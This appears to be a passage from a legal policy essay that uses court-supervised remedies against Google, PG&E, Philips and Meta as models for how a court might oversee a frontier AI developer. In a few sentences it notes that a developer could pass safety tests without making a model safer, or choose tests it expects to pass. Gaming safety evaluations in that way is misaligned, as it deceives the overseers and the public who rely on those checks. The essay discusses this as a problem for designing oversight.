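In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the same trial court, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results through exclusive distribution agreements, including deals that made it the default search engine on phones. After a separate trial on remedies, he announced his main conclusions on September 2, 2025 and told the parties to agree on the text of a judgment. They agreed on little, so he issued his own final judgment on December 5. It took effect on February 3, 2026 and lasts six years unless he extends it or ends it early.

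*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) divides the remedies into three groups. The first limits Google's distribution contracts, for example by capping default deals at one year. The second makes Google share parts of its web index and some data about how people use its search engine. The third makes Google supply search results and text ads to qualified competitors. These competitors can use Google's search results for at most 40% of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that.

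The judgment regulates Google's dealings with other companies and largely leaves its product design alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recalls that Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, a complete ban on payments for default placement, or "choice screens" that ask users to pick a search engine. He wanted evidence for each remedy, and he rejected the payment ban because he expected it to harm third parties. He also cited a Supreme Court warning that courts should not impose a duty to deal with competitors if they cannot explain or reasonably supervise that duty. The D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from his court, gave a similar warning about product design in 1998.

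Some of the proposed terms failed because they were vague. Judge Mehta refused to forbid Google from "circumventing" the order because the term did not meet the standard of Rule 65(d) (passage reproduced in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) nevertheless requires the Technical Committee to notify the plaintiffs immediately if it has reason to believe that Google is trying to circumvent the judgment or its purposes. A reviewer can therefore watch for conduct that the order describes too vaguely to punish. The same approach might suit an AI order, since nobody can list in advance every way a developer could pass a safety test without making the model safer.

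The judgment also requires Google to periodically report changes it makes to the auction that sells its text ads, and to either disclose each change publicly or explain why it need not. The plaintiffs, with advice from the committee, propose which changes Google must report. Google must report changes that result from experiments on a fraction of its traffic, but not the experiments themselves. An order about an AI model would also need to specify which changes to report, because developers adjust models and filters far more often than they announce new ones.

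### Bringing chatbots into a case about search

Between the liability trial and the remedies trial, generative AI products such as chatbots became a serious threat to search engines. Google argued that these products fell outside the markets in the case. Judge Mehta included them anyway, partly to prevent Google from using its dominance in search to win the new market. AI companies can therefore qualify to receive Google's data and search results, and Google may not use its contracts to keep phone makers from installing rival AI products.

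It was hard to define which generative AI products the judgment should cover. The plaintiffs proposed any product that uses generative AI. Judge Mehta thought this far too broad, because it would include a nearly endless range of products unrelated to search. Google proposed several narrow categories, which could have left out some of its own AI products. Mehta took the plaintiffs' wording and added a limit from Google's, so the judgment covers products only if answering information-seeking questions on a wide variety of topics is "among [their] principal functions".

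This definition does not depend on a model's name or technical design, so Google cannot escape it by replacing Gemini, its current AI system, with a successor. A safety order could use a similar definition, such as any model that the company lets run code on outside networks.

### A larger committee with more influence

The Google judgment borrows much of its wording from the Microsoft one, but it widens the committee's expertise and gives its findings more weight.

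| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Expertise | Software design and programming | Some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security |
| Selection | One by the plaintiffs, one by Microsoft, the third by those two | One each by the Justice Department, a Colorado-led group of states, and Google; a majority of those three picks two more |
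| Ban on earlier work for the company or a competitor | One year | Six months |
| Ban on later work for them | Two years | One year |
| Access to software | Source code | Source code and algorithms |
| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Findings as evidence | Never in an enforcement proceeding | Allowed when a plaintiff enforces the judgment |
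| Planned term | Five years | Six years |

Besides monitoring, the Google committee recommends security standards for competitors that receive data, audits those competitors and advises on how often Google must release data. Google can object to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires, and Judge Mehta will hear the objection. According to Courthouse News, he called the committee an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the remedies and said he was wary of refereeing small disputes.

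### Slow progress in 2026

By late May 2026, nearly four months after the judgment took effect, Google had not had to share any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet set out licence terms or privacy safeguards, and that there were no criteria for deciding which companies qualified as competitors.

One dispute was over how much Google may see of the confidential information the committee gets from Google's rivals. Google wanted automatic access to everything from outside companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), dated May 29, Judge Mehta limited this to material the committee had relied on for the important parts of its recommendation, because companies might otherwise stop talking to it. The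 Colorado-led states wanted to withhold rivals' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless the judge ordered disclosure. He refused a blanket rule but required Google to believe in good faith that it needs the material to assess a recommendation. A committee on AI safety would face similar arguments if it relied on information from worried employees or outside researchers.

In November the committee advised the judge that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means feeding the results to a model so that it bases its answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Google has separately accused the plaintiffs of seeking measures that go beyond the remedies order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

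Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to keep AI companies from receiving its data, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the states also want the court to consider a ban on default payments. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but it is unclear whether the court agreed to that date. The appeals court may therefore change or abolish the system the committee is building.

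Full compliance might not restore competition either. Sharma expects the contract limits to achieve little, because Google can still pay to be the default and no rival can outbid it. He is more hopeful about sharing data and search results, if the data is recent and the licences are flexible.

Other judges are using the same model despite these delays. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising technology business and instead ordered changes to how it works with other companies' systems. She also ordered six years of oversight by a compliance monitor and a technical committee, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A month later, the Justice Department and Google were disputing the deadlines and who would monitor compliance (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*, 2026).

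### How much of this would work for AI safety

A court supervising an AI developer would need something closer to these committees than to Guidehouse. The Microsoft case suggests a staff of dozens, paid for by the developer and prepared to stay for years. Recruiting them would be difficult because many of the people who know how to train and test frontier models work for the few companies that build them, and a two-year ban on working for any competitor afterwards would deter many of them. The shorter bans in the Google judgment, which the court can waive, look more realistic.

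Access to source code would be much less useful for AI, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters. A less prominent clause in both judgments is a better starting point. It gives the committee reasonable access to any system that the company's own staff can use. An AI order should explicitly include unreleased models.

The rule against public statements would need to change too. Silence about Microsoft's documentation did little harm to the public, but people who use an AI system have an interest in knowing that a court's reviewers consider it dangerous. The committee could publish a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

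The biggest difference is that an AI model's faults are harder to confirm. If the committee and Microsoft disagreed about a protocol document, they could run Windows and see who was right. AI safety has no equivalent reference. A model may do something dangerous once in several thousand attempts, and experts may disagree about whether it was dangerous at all. A committee could still keep a list of faults, but it would be harder to tell when one had been fixed. An engineer could confirm that Microsoft had corrected a document, whereas tests on a retrained model give only partial evidence that the bad behaviour is gone.

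Microsoft's rivals also had the skill to spot faults in the documents and a commercial reason to complain about them. People harmed by an AI system may not know that it caused the harm, so a committee supervising the system would have to look for most problems itself.

Delay would also do more damage in an AI case than it did in Microsoft's, where rivals lost business while the company rewrote its documents. If an AI developer took three years to fix a dangerous model that remained in service, the public would be at risk throughout. The court's order would therefore need to restrict the model temporarily from the first day, for example by limiting who can use it or which tools it can access, until the committee confirms that the permanent fix works.

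## PG&amp;E and Philips: courts supervising physical safety

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in California. It was on criminal probation in a federal court from 2017 to 2022, and during those years its power lines started some of the worst wildfires in the state's history. Judge William Alsup could not take the grid out of service while the company repaired it, so the case shows what a court can do about a dangerous product that people depend on. In 2024 another federal court dealt with breathing machines made by Philips Respironics, a hazard that it could keep off the market.

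### Probation after a gas explosion

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of six felonies for knowingly violating safety standards and obstructing the federal investigation. In January 2017 the court imposed the largest fine the law allowed and five years of probation with an outside monitor, Mark Filip.

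Corporate probation works much like a supervised injunction. The company must obey conditions that the judge can change as events unfold. But the conditions must be reasonably related to the crime and the aims of sentencing, and the term is generally limited to five years.

Filip originally had to check PG&E's ethics programme and whether the company met fifteen technical requirements for its gas business. Ten of the fifteen cite decisions of the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), or recommendations of the federal accident investigators, so the court was mostly enforcing standards that specialists had already written.

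This part of the supervision went well, according to Filip's final report, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021). PG&E had to strength-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in 2017 and 2018, and it tested 540. No pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. Such explosions are rare, so that record proves little, and PG&E had begun some of the reforms before Filip arrived. Better evidence of his own effect comes from 2020, when his team noticed that episodes of excess pressure were becoming more common and pressed senior managers about it. The managers brought forward training planned for the following spring, and large episodes became less frequent in 2021.

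### From pipelines to trees

The state fire department, CAL FIRE, found that PG&E had caused eighteen wildfires in 2017. According to Sandoval, a former CPUC commissioner, Judge Alsup tentatively concluded that the most common cause of the 2017 fires was contact between vegetation and uninsulated wires. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of the company's transmission towers failed and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

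In January 2019 Alsup proposed a drastic remedy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2019) would have required PG&E to re-inspect its entire grid by June 21 and remove or trim every tree that could fall on a line in high wind. An engineer would have had to certify under oath the winds in which each segment was safe. PG&E could then have used only the segments rated safe for the wind at the time, regardless of inconvenience to customers or lost revenue. The aim was to prevent PG&E from causing any fires that season. Alsup invited the CPUC to offer a better plan.

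PG&E's *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019) estimated that the company would have to remove 100 million trees, which would take more than 650,000 full-time workers and cost $75 billion to $150 billion. These estimates suited PG&E's case, but even a tenth of that workforce would have been hard to find in five months.

PG&E also made arguments that did not depend on the estimates. Blackouts can kill, because hospitals, water systems and emergency services need electricity, and the CPUC had warned about this a month earlier. Clearing trees everywhere would take crews away from the most dangerous places. A regulator can hear from everyone affected before writing a rule, whereas Alsup had asked for briefs from a few parties within two weeks. PG&E did not object to a larger role for the monitor.

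Alsup gave up most of the proposal. He had already found that PG&E had violated its probation, as the public broadcaster KQED reported, but in March he put forward a narrower set of terms. In April 2019 he imposed five conditions:

- PG&E must obey all existing laws on clearing vegetation near power lines.
- It must meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan.
- The monitor would inspect its tree work and equipment without warning.
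- It must keep accurate records of the tree work.
- It must commit enough money and staff, and pay no dividends until it complied with the vegetation laws.

The dividend ban reflected Alsup's view of the cause. KUNR (2019) quoted him as saying that PG&E had paid out $4.5 billion in dividends while its tree budget withered.

Even the first condition was disputed. In a filing that March, PG&E (2019) argued that perfect compliance would require extensive clear-cutting, so ordering it would probably lead to violations. It quoted CAL FIRE's view that whether a healthy tree is a hazard depends on the facts about that tree. Although experts had applied the law for years, what counted as safe was still open to argument.

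### The dispute over power shut-offs

Alsup postponed the hardest question, when PG&E must cut power in a windstorm, until he saw what the CPUC decided. He told the company he was willing to take the blame for blackouts, according to KQED's *Judge: PG&E Paid Out Stock Dividends Instead of Trimming Trees*.

Alsup never ordered a shut-off programme, but PG&E ran one anyway. He later described this as a reversal by a company that had fought his proposal. He may have hastened the programme, but PG&E had told him in January 2019 that it already had a shut-off plan, and Filip dated the programme to 2018.

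Cutting the power almost certainly prevented fires. After 19 shut-offs, PG&E recorded about 1,450 cases of damage or hazards on the lines, such as fallen branches. Any of these could have started a fire if the power had been on, though nobody knows how many would have. But on several occasions PG&E cut the power without warning every affected customer, and some of those it missed relied on electrical medical equipment.

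In 2020 a tree fell on a live line during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup blamed PG&E for loosening its shut-off criteria after customers complained. Claims Journal's *PG&E Judge Proposes Stricter Probation After Wildfires* (2020) reported that he proposed stricter probation terms that December. PG&E eventually agreed to consider how many trees near a line were tall enough to hit it, although state officials and regulators warned that wider outages would cause other serious problems, according to Courthouse News. The change seems to have depended on the company's consent, since Filip's list of imposed conditions includes none from 2021.

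The forecasts in this dispute depended heavily on the comparison used. One study estimated that Alsup's proposal would have produced 55% more shut-offs over the previous decade, but PG&E had no shut-off programme for most of that time. Alsup asked for a comparison with what had actually happened. Courthouse News reported that, under the new estimates, the proposal would have led to five shut-offs instead of eight in 2019 and the same number in 2020, although six of the 2020 shut-offs would have been larger and affected 12% more customers.

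### What the monitor's inspectors found

Filip's team began checking tree work in the field in spring 2019. Along more than 70 miles of line, it found 2,670 trees of high-risk species that PG&E had not recorded, according to ABC10. In at least one case, a contractor had falsely reported dealing with a dangerous tree, KQED reported. PG&E then rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers.

The table shows the later results for "enhanced" tree work, a more thorough programme for areas at high risk of fire. A fault is a dangerous tree that crews missed, or a branch they left hanging over a line or too close to it. The rates per mile are calculated from Filip's totals. The last column covers all the enhanced work PG&E did each year, though only up to autumn for 2021, and uses the company's own risk rankings.

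| Period | Miles inspected | Trees inspected | Faults | Faults per mile | Trees without a fault | Share of PG&E's work in the riskiest tenth of miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2019 | 324 | 25,165 | 355 | 1.1 | 98.6% | 18.6% (full year) |
| 2020 | 42 | 11,280 | 149 | 3.5 | 98.7% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 200 | 32,269 | 154 | 0.8 | 99.5% | 82.8% |

In 2020 Filip warned that missed trees had risen from about one per mile to nearly five, NBC Bay Area reported. The final figures for that year were also worse per mile than in 2019, but slightly better per tree, because the stretches inspected in 2020 had more than three times as many trees per mile. The rate per tree is a better measure of how careful the crews were, and the rate per mile is a better measure of how much danger they left behind. A court that had set a target for only one of these rates could have misjudged whether PG&E was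 improving.

The last column shows a bigger problem, which is that PG&E did much of its work in low-risk areas after telling Alsup in 2019 that clearing trees everywhere would waste effort there. It had promised to cover 2,455 miles that year. Courthouse News reported Filip's finding that about 59% of the work was on lower-risk lines, and that 92% of the miles covered through November had needed no trimming. Some stretches had no trees around them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020).

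Alsup's second condition had made that mileage target enforceable in court, which probably added to the pressure to choose miles that were easy to complete. A developer ordered to run a set number of safety tests on an AI model would have a similar reason to choose tests it expected to pass.

Filip reported the problem in October 2020. That fall a new chief risk officer set up a committee to send crews to the most dangerous lines first, and in 2021 the crews did most of their work there. The CPUC also adopted a resolution in April 2021 that led to a corrective plan and regular progress reports, including PG&E (2021). This is the clearest sign that the monitoring changed what the company did. A reviewer who checked only the mileage, as Guidehouse checked Meta's arithmetic, would have missed the problem.

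The work was still not good enough. Filip estimated that crews missed about 60,000 trees across the high-risk areas in 2021. By his measure, inspections of poles and other equipment got worse. PG&E's inspectors had overlooked a physical defect on about 12% of the distribution structures his team checked in 2019, and on 27% in 2021. More than 500,000 repair orders were outstanding. One small fire in June 2021 started when a rotten crossarm broke, nearly two years after PG&E had first identified it for repair.

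PG&E also counted lines it had rebuilt after wildfires toward its target for strengthening its lines. Without this rebuilding, it would have missed the target in both 2019 and 2020.

### Alsup's verdict

A few days before the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup assessed it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022). The court had tried to rehabilitate PG&E, he wrote, but "I must acknowledge failure." While on probation, the company had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. He estimated that PG&E would need at least seven more years to catch up on its tree work.

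Alsup blamed two habits. One was PG&E's reliance on outside contractors to find and remove dangerous trees, which saved money and gave it someone to blame in court. In early 2020 he had considered making the company hire enough of its own crews to do all this work, but the condition he imposed that August required only about thirty inspectors. He now regretted not requiring more.

PG&E was also too reluctant to turn the power off. At dawn on July 13, 2021, it learned of an outage on a ten-mile line in the mountains. Two of the line's three customers had already lost power, and the third had a backup battery. PG&E left the line on while it looked for the fault. A tree had fallen against a live wire and had caught fire by the time a worker reached it that afternoon. This became the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history.

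### Did the supervision fail?

Alsup's count of deaths is slightly too high for the probation years because it includes two people killed by a 2015 fire. Filip's report lists 111 deaths from 2017 to 2021, and KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* gives the same number.

Of those 111 people, 106 died in the fires of 2017 and 2018, before Alsup had imposed any conditions about wildfires. He can fairly say that probation did not prevent those deaths, but they are not evidence that his tree conditions failed. Five people died in the later fires, but this doesn't prove that the conditions worked, because the Camp Fire alone killed 84 people and another fire near a town could have made the later death toll much higher. The area burned is evidence against success, since the later Zogg and Dixie fires accounted for about a million of the 1.5 million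 acres.

Nobody can know how many fires PG&E would have caused without the court's supervision. Drought made the forests easier to burn, and the company had neglected its trees and equipment for decades. Alsup said that drought hadn't started the fires and was a reason to do more work. He was right about PG&E's duty, but drought still makes it harder to judge how well the supervision worked, because the same spark does more damage in a dry year.

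Counting the fires that power lines start, rather than the damage those fires do, partly avoids this problem. After the Dixie Fire, PG&E adjusted equipment on its lines to cut the power faster when something touched a wire. It reported 46% fewer ignitions in high-risk areas than its three-year average. The evidence covered only a few months, and CPUC staff (2021) noted that the change, on 11,500 miles of line, had caused hundreds of unplanned outages. No court order had required the change. Alsup asked why PG&E had not done it before the fire, but in five years neither he nor the monitor had made it a condition of probation.

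PG&E's gas business is a rough comparison for its electric business. It had the same owner, court and monitor, and it improved much more. But its reforms had started years earlier, and it did not have to inspect millions of growing trees every year.

Alsup's powers were limited as well. He could not raise PG&E's rates to pay for repairs. Victims asked him to extend the probation, but the closest precedent suggested that five years was the maximum, and federal prosecutors did not ask for more time. He suggested splitting PG&E into at least two companies but did not order it.

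PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) credited the court and the monitor, among others, with making the grid safer. The company had an interest in reporting progress, but Filip also found that its practices were becoming safer, though he called the results on wildfires inadequate. The evidence suggests that supervision improved the tree work and the choice of where to do it, but does not show whether this reduced deaths or destruction. A separate judgment over the Dixie Fire soon placed PG&E under another outside monitor, who described the first year's work in an *Annual Compliance Report*.

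### Philips: an agency decides when sales resume

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and sleep apnoea machines, which keep people breathing at night by pushing air through a mask. In 2021 it recalled millions of these devices because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and patients might inhale the particles or chemicals it gave off.

In April 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania entered a consent decree between Philips and the US government. The decree stops the company from selling most new sleep and breathing machines in the United States until it has fixed its manufacturing and quality controls. Philips can still service machines patients already have and supply masks and spare parts. It must also carry out a plan, agreed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to help patients affected by the recall.

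Philips has to hire independent experts to inspect its operations and certify whether they comply with the law. The FDA reviews the experts' work, can inspect the company itself, and decides when the restrictions on sales end. Delay therefore costs Philips money, whereas PG&E kept selling electricity while it fell behind on clearing trees near its power lines.

It is unclear how much of the certification Philips has completed or whether the FDA has allowed any of the restricted sales to resume. The decree was not responsible for removing the dangerous foam, since the recall came almost three years earlier. At most, the decree could prevent a future defect, and that effect will be hard to observe.

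### The difference a regulator makes

The judge in the Philips case could order the company to comply with existing federal rules and leave the technical decisions about how to make a safe breathing machine to the FDA. Those rules required manufacturers to control their designs, investigate complaints and correct known faults, and FDA inspectors had long experience of enforcing such rules.

Alsup often acted ahead of the regulator. When he proposed his rule on shut-offs, the CPUC was still working out its own policy, so he had to invent a standard, which PG&E could attack as unworkable. He then relied on state law and the company's state-approved plan, but the plan's targets were too weak, and Filip found that PG&E largely met them and still caused deadly fires. The CPUC had approved lowering the annual target for enhanced tree work from about 2,450 miles to 1,800.

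A regulator's approval can give false comfort. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) describes how PG&E met the legal requirements for a state safety certificate at about the time Alsup called it "a continuing menace to California". The FDA's role is valuable only if its standards are good and it is willing to make a company wait for approval.

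A judge supervising a frontier AI developer would start closer to Alsup's position. For AI models, no American agency has the FDA's combination of detailed safety rules, inspectors and control over sales, although government testing institutes or private evaluators might supply part of it. Without such help, the judge would have to choose between writing a technical standard and enforcing the developer's own.

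## Facebook and Instagram for teenagers: one negotiated order and one imposed order

In August 2026 two American courts ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram to protect teenagers. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court issued the first order, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), on August 6 after a trial. On August 26 a federal judge in Oakland, California, entered a consent judgment that Meta had negotiated with the attorneys general of most US states. Social media has no regulator like the FDA, with detailed safety rules and the power to hold back a product, so the safety terms had to come from the judge in New Mexico and from the parties in Oakland. Both orders deal with the same apps and much the same harms, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between a negotiated redesign and one imposed after a trial.

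### A settlement in the second week of trial

A coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023. According to State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states accused the company of misleading the public about the dangers its platforms pose to young people. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Meta disputed the claims.

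The trial covered consumer-protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and COPPA claims by 29 states (The Star, *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026). The two sides settled in the trial's second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). The deal covers four dozen states, including some that were not part of the trial, plus the District of Columbia and three territories.

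A federal judge in California may enter a consent judgment if it is fair, reasonable and equitable and does not violate the law or public policy. If the two sides bargained at arm's length, the judge can presume that the deal is valid. The parties told the court that they had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on all sides. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day they filed it, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). She already knew the case well, but the legal standard did not require her to test whether each term would protect teenagers, and she can hardly have done so.

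Meta agreed to pay the states and territories roughly $12.7 billion over ten years. Scientific American reported that Meta will pay another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok match that sum and accept one-hour daily limits, a night-time safety mode and age checks. This unusual term is meant to address a basic weakness of injunctions, that they bind only the defendant. A teenager whom Instagram cuts off after two hours can open TikTok. Meta (2026) made the same point when it announced the deal and called on both companies to adopt its measures.

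The condition gives the states a large financial reason to press Meta's rivals. It also serves Meta, which would rather pay more and have its competitors under the same limits than lose teenagers to them. An AI developer negotiating a similar decree would also worry about losing customers, and might accept stricter terms if it could get a similar condition.

### The features Meta must change

Several terms of the consent judgment require design changes. Facebook and Instagram must limit teenagers to a default of two hours a day across both apps and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must keep push notifications off during school hours, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. It must also hide like counts by default. PPC Land reported that the company has six months to make the product changes.

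Meta has said that teenagers cannot turn off the daily limits, and the settlement also adds controls for parents. "Default" therefore presumably means that parents can relax some of the settings but their children cannot.

Evidence from the New Mexico trial helps explain why the states wanted these features. In a May 2020 presentation, Meta's staff drew an arrow from "fewer notifications" to "fewer sessions" and another from there to "less time spent". An August 2022 presentation estimated that 7.4% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it late at night, when most people would probably be losing sleep. A night block directly addresses this late-night use.

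A reviewer can check most of these terms with a test account, for example by registering as a 15-year-old, using the two apps for two hours and seeing whether they stop working. But a test account cannot show how real teenagers respond. Some will open a second account, and a limit that counts time across two apps works only if Meta knows that both accounts belong to the same person. Others will claim to be adults, and none of the protections will apply to them. The design terms therefore depend on identifying users and their ages, which is much harder to get right.

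### How many teenagers Meta may mistake for adults

The settlement agreement attached to the consent judgment limits how often Meta may misclassify teenagers as adults. The limits differ by age band, age-checking method, and year. They are performance terms, broadly like the targets in the 2022 housing settlement.

Separate ceilings for the two age bands prevent Meta from offsetting a poor result in one with a good result in the other. Software can distinguish a 13-year-old from an adult more easily than it can distinguish a 17-year-old from someone who has just turned 18. If Meta had to meet only an overall limit of 5%, and equal numbers of younger and older teenagers used its apps, it could comply while missing 1% of one group and 9% of the other.

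Under the 5% ceiling, Meta can mistake 50,000 of every million teenagers who use the apps for adults without breaking the order. Each of those teenagers loses the daily limit, the night block and the other default protections, because these all depend on the same decision about age.

The result changes if the million users include adults. About 16% of Instagram's monthly users in New Mexico in March 2024 were aged 13 to 17, according to internal Meta data supplied for the trial in that state. At that rate, a million users would include about 160,000 teenagers and 840,000 adults, and a 5% ceiling would allow Meta to miss about 8,000 teenagers.

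It is also important to define what the 5% is a percentage of. Here it means 5% of all teenagers. Suppose the parties had instead limited the share of supposed adults who were really teenagers. If Meta classified all 840,000 adults correctly, it could then add about 44,200 teenagers to them before the share reached 5%:

44,200 ÷ (840,000 + 44,200) ≈ 5%

That would be more than a quarter of the teenagers in the example. Both versions can be called a "5% error rate", so a reader who saw only that number could not tell which one a court had ordered.

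A ceiling on missed teenagers also doesn't limit how many adults Meta wrongly treats as teenagers. Meta could miss fewer teenagers by treating every user whose age is in doubt as one. If it wrongly did this to 5% of the adults in the example, 42,000 people would face a two-hour limit and a night block until they proved their age. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), Kate Ruane, free-expression director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the tools for parents but warned that invasive age checks on all users threaten privacy and free expression. This problem has no complete solution, because an order that protects only teenagers requires the company to learn who is a teenager, and any method that makes fewer mistakes is likely to need more information about people.

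### Testing the age checks

Guidehouse could recalculate Meta's housing figures from a table of counts. An auditor cannot count the teenagers Meta has missed this way, because Meta's records show them as adults. The auditor needs a group of users whose real ages are known from another source, such as identity documents or school records.

The size of that group affects how precise the result is. Suppose Meta's software actually misses 5% of teenagers in some age band and the auditor tests a random sample of 2,000. The usual margin of error is about one percentage point, so the sample could give a result anywhere from 4% to 6%. With a 5% ceiling, chance would decide whether Meta passed. A sample of 20,000 would reduce the margin to about 0.3 points. The order, or the auditor's test plan, should specify what happens when a result is within the margin of error of the ceiling.

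Finding a representative sample is harder. Teenagers who agree to show an auditor their documents are probably less likely than others to have lied about their age to get an adult account, so a test that relied on volunteers would make the software look better than it is. Invented accounts, which Guidehouse used to test Meta's race estimates, would not help much, because software that infers age from activity needs months of real activity and an invented teenager has none.

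Like the housing targets, the ceilings still apply when Meta replaces its software. But each ceiling covers only one method, so if a company adopts a method that the parties did not foresee, no ceiling will cover it. An order of this kind therefore also needs a rule for new methods.

Children under 13 raise a separate legal problem. Meta has to develop software to recognize them, and training it requires data from users who really are under 13. The states had accused Meta of, among other things, illegally collecting and using such data. The settling states therefore gave up their child-privacy claims over the data this software needs, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Meta has a year to develop, train and initially test a prototype, and this duty depends on the states' release of those claims.

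The states thus gave Meta legal protection in return for a better safeguard. An AI order might need a similar bargain. For example, a developer that has to train a filter to recognize instructions for making a pathogen must first collect such instructions, and its lawyers would want the court's order to cover this.

### Answering reports within six hours

Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of problems within six hours. This is a performance term too. It is easier to check than the age ceilings because Meta's systems can record when a report arrived and when someone answered it.

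The target allows 1,000 late answers for every 10,000 reports, whichever reports they are for. Meta could still meet the 90% target if it answered spam complaints in minutes but took three days to answer reports of threats to publish a child's nude photographs. An auditor could guard against this by measuring urgent categories separately, just as the age ceilings separate the bands.

A fast answer may be useless. The New Mexico trial provided an example, although it concerned reports that Meta sends to the police rather than reports from teenagers. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that most of the tips his unit received from Meta were "junk". Meta sent many of them without human review, and the police needed a warrant to view the contents of about 75% of its tips, a higher rate than for any other platform. Automation lets a company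 respond quickly to almost everything, so a court that wants teenagers to get help should have a reviewer read a sample of the answers.

### Who checks the consent judgment

An independent auditor and the settling states will monitor Meta's compliance. The states act through a committee, which spares Meta from dealing separately with some fifty attorneys general and lets smaller states draw on the expertise of larger ones. The agreement also provides for corrective plans, so a missed target should lead to a repair before a contempt hearing. The housing settlement worked similarly.

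According to ComplexDiscovery, the obligations last a decade, longer than the planned terms of the Microsoft and Google judgments. A long term suits error ceilings that change from year to year. It also means the auditor will probably spend most of the decade checking software that does not exist yet, and teenagers may stop using the apps during that time.

The auditor has a narrower job than the technical committee had in the Microsoft case. The auditor needs enough access to repeat the age tests and examine how the company handles reports, but does not have to understand how Facebook and Instagram work as a whole. This makes the job manageable, but it also means the auditor could certify every figure correctly without learning much about whether the apps had become safer.

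### New Mexico's case: social media as a polluting factory

New Mexico had sued Meta separately in December 2023. In the first phase of the trial, which ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury considered whether the company had misled the state's residents. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In the second phase, over three weeks in May, Biedscheid heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

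A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. New Mexico's statute also requires that the defendant acted knowingly and without lawful authority. Traditional cases involve things like smoke from a junkyard or sewage in groundwater. According to one authority that Biedscheid cited, polluting a stream is not automatically a public nuisance when fifty landowners beside it lose their water, but it becomes one if the pollution closes a public beach or kills fish that anyone has a right to catch.

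The state therefore had to show more than harm to many individual teenagers. Biedscheid found that the harm had spread to public institutions. A former school principal testified that problems from students' social media use took up an inordinate amount of staff time. A child-welfare expert testified that the police lacked the resources to fully investigate every report of child exploitation they received, and a psychiatrist testified that children in crisis slept in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a bed. Biedscheid also relied on a 1940 case about an unskilled medical practitioner to show that a nuisance need not involve land.

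Meta had compared its platforms to a factory that pollutes the air, to show how little a court could order. It argued that a judge may stop the emissions and have them cleaned up, but may not close the factory, obstruct its production, or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but applied it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

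This let him order changes to the apps' design while leaving the posts alone. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a website is generally not liable for what its users post. Biedscheid followed Nevada's Supreme Court and two federal appeals courts in concluding that the law did not protect Meta from a claim about its own design choices. One of those appeals courts had let a lawsuit proceed over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving.

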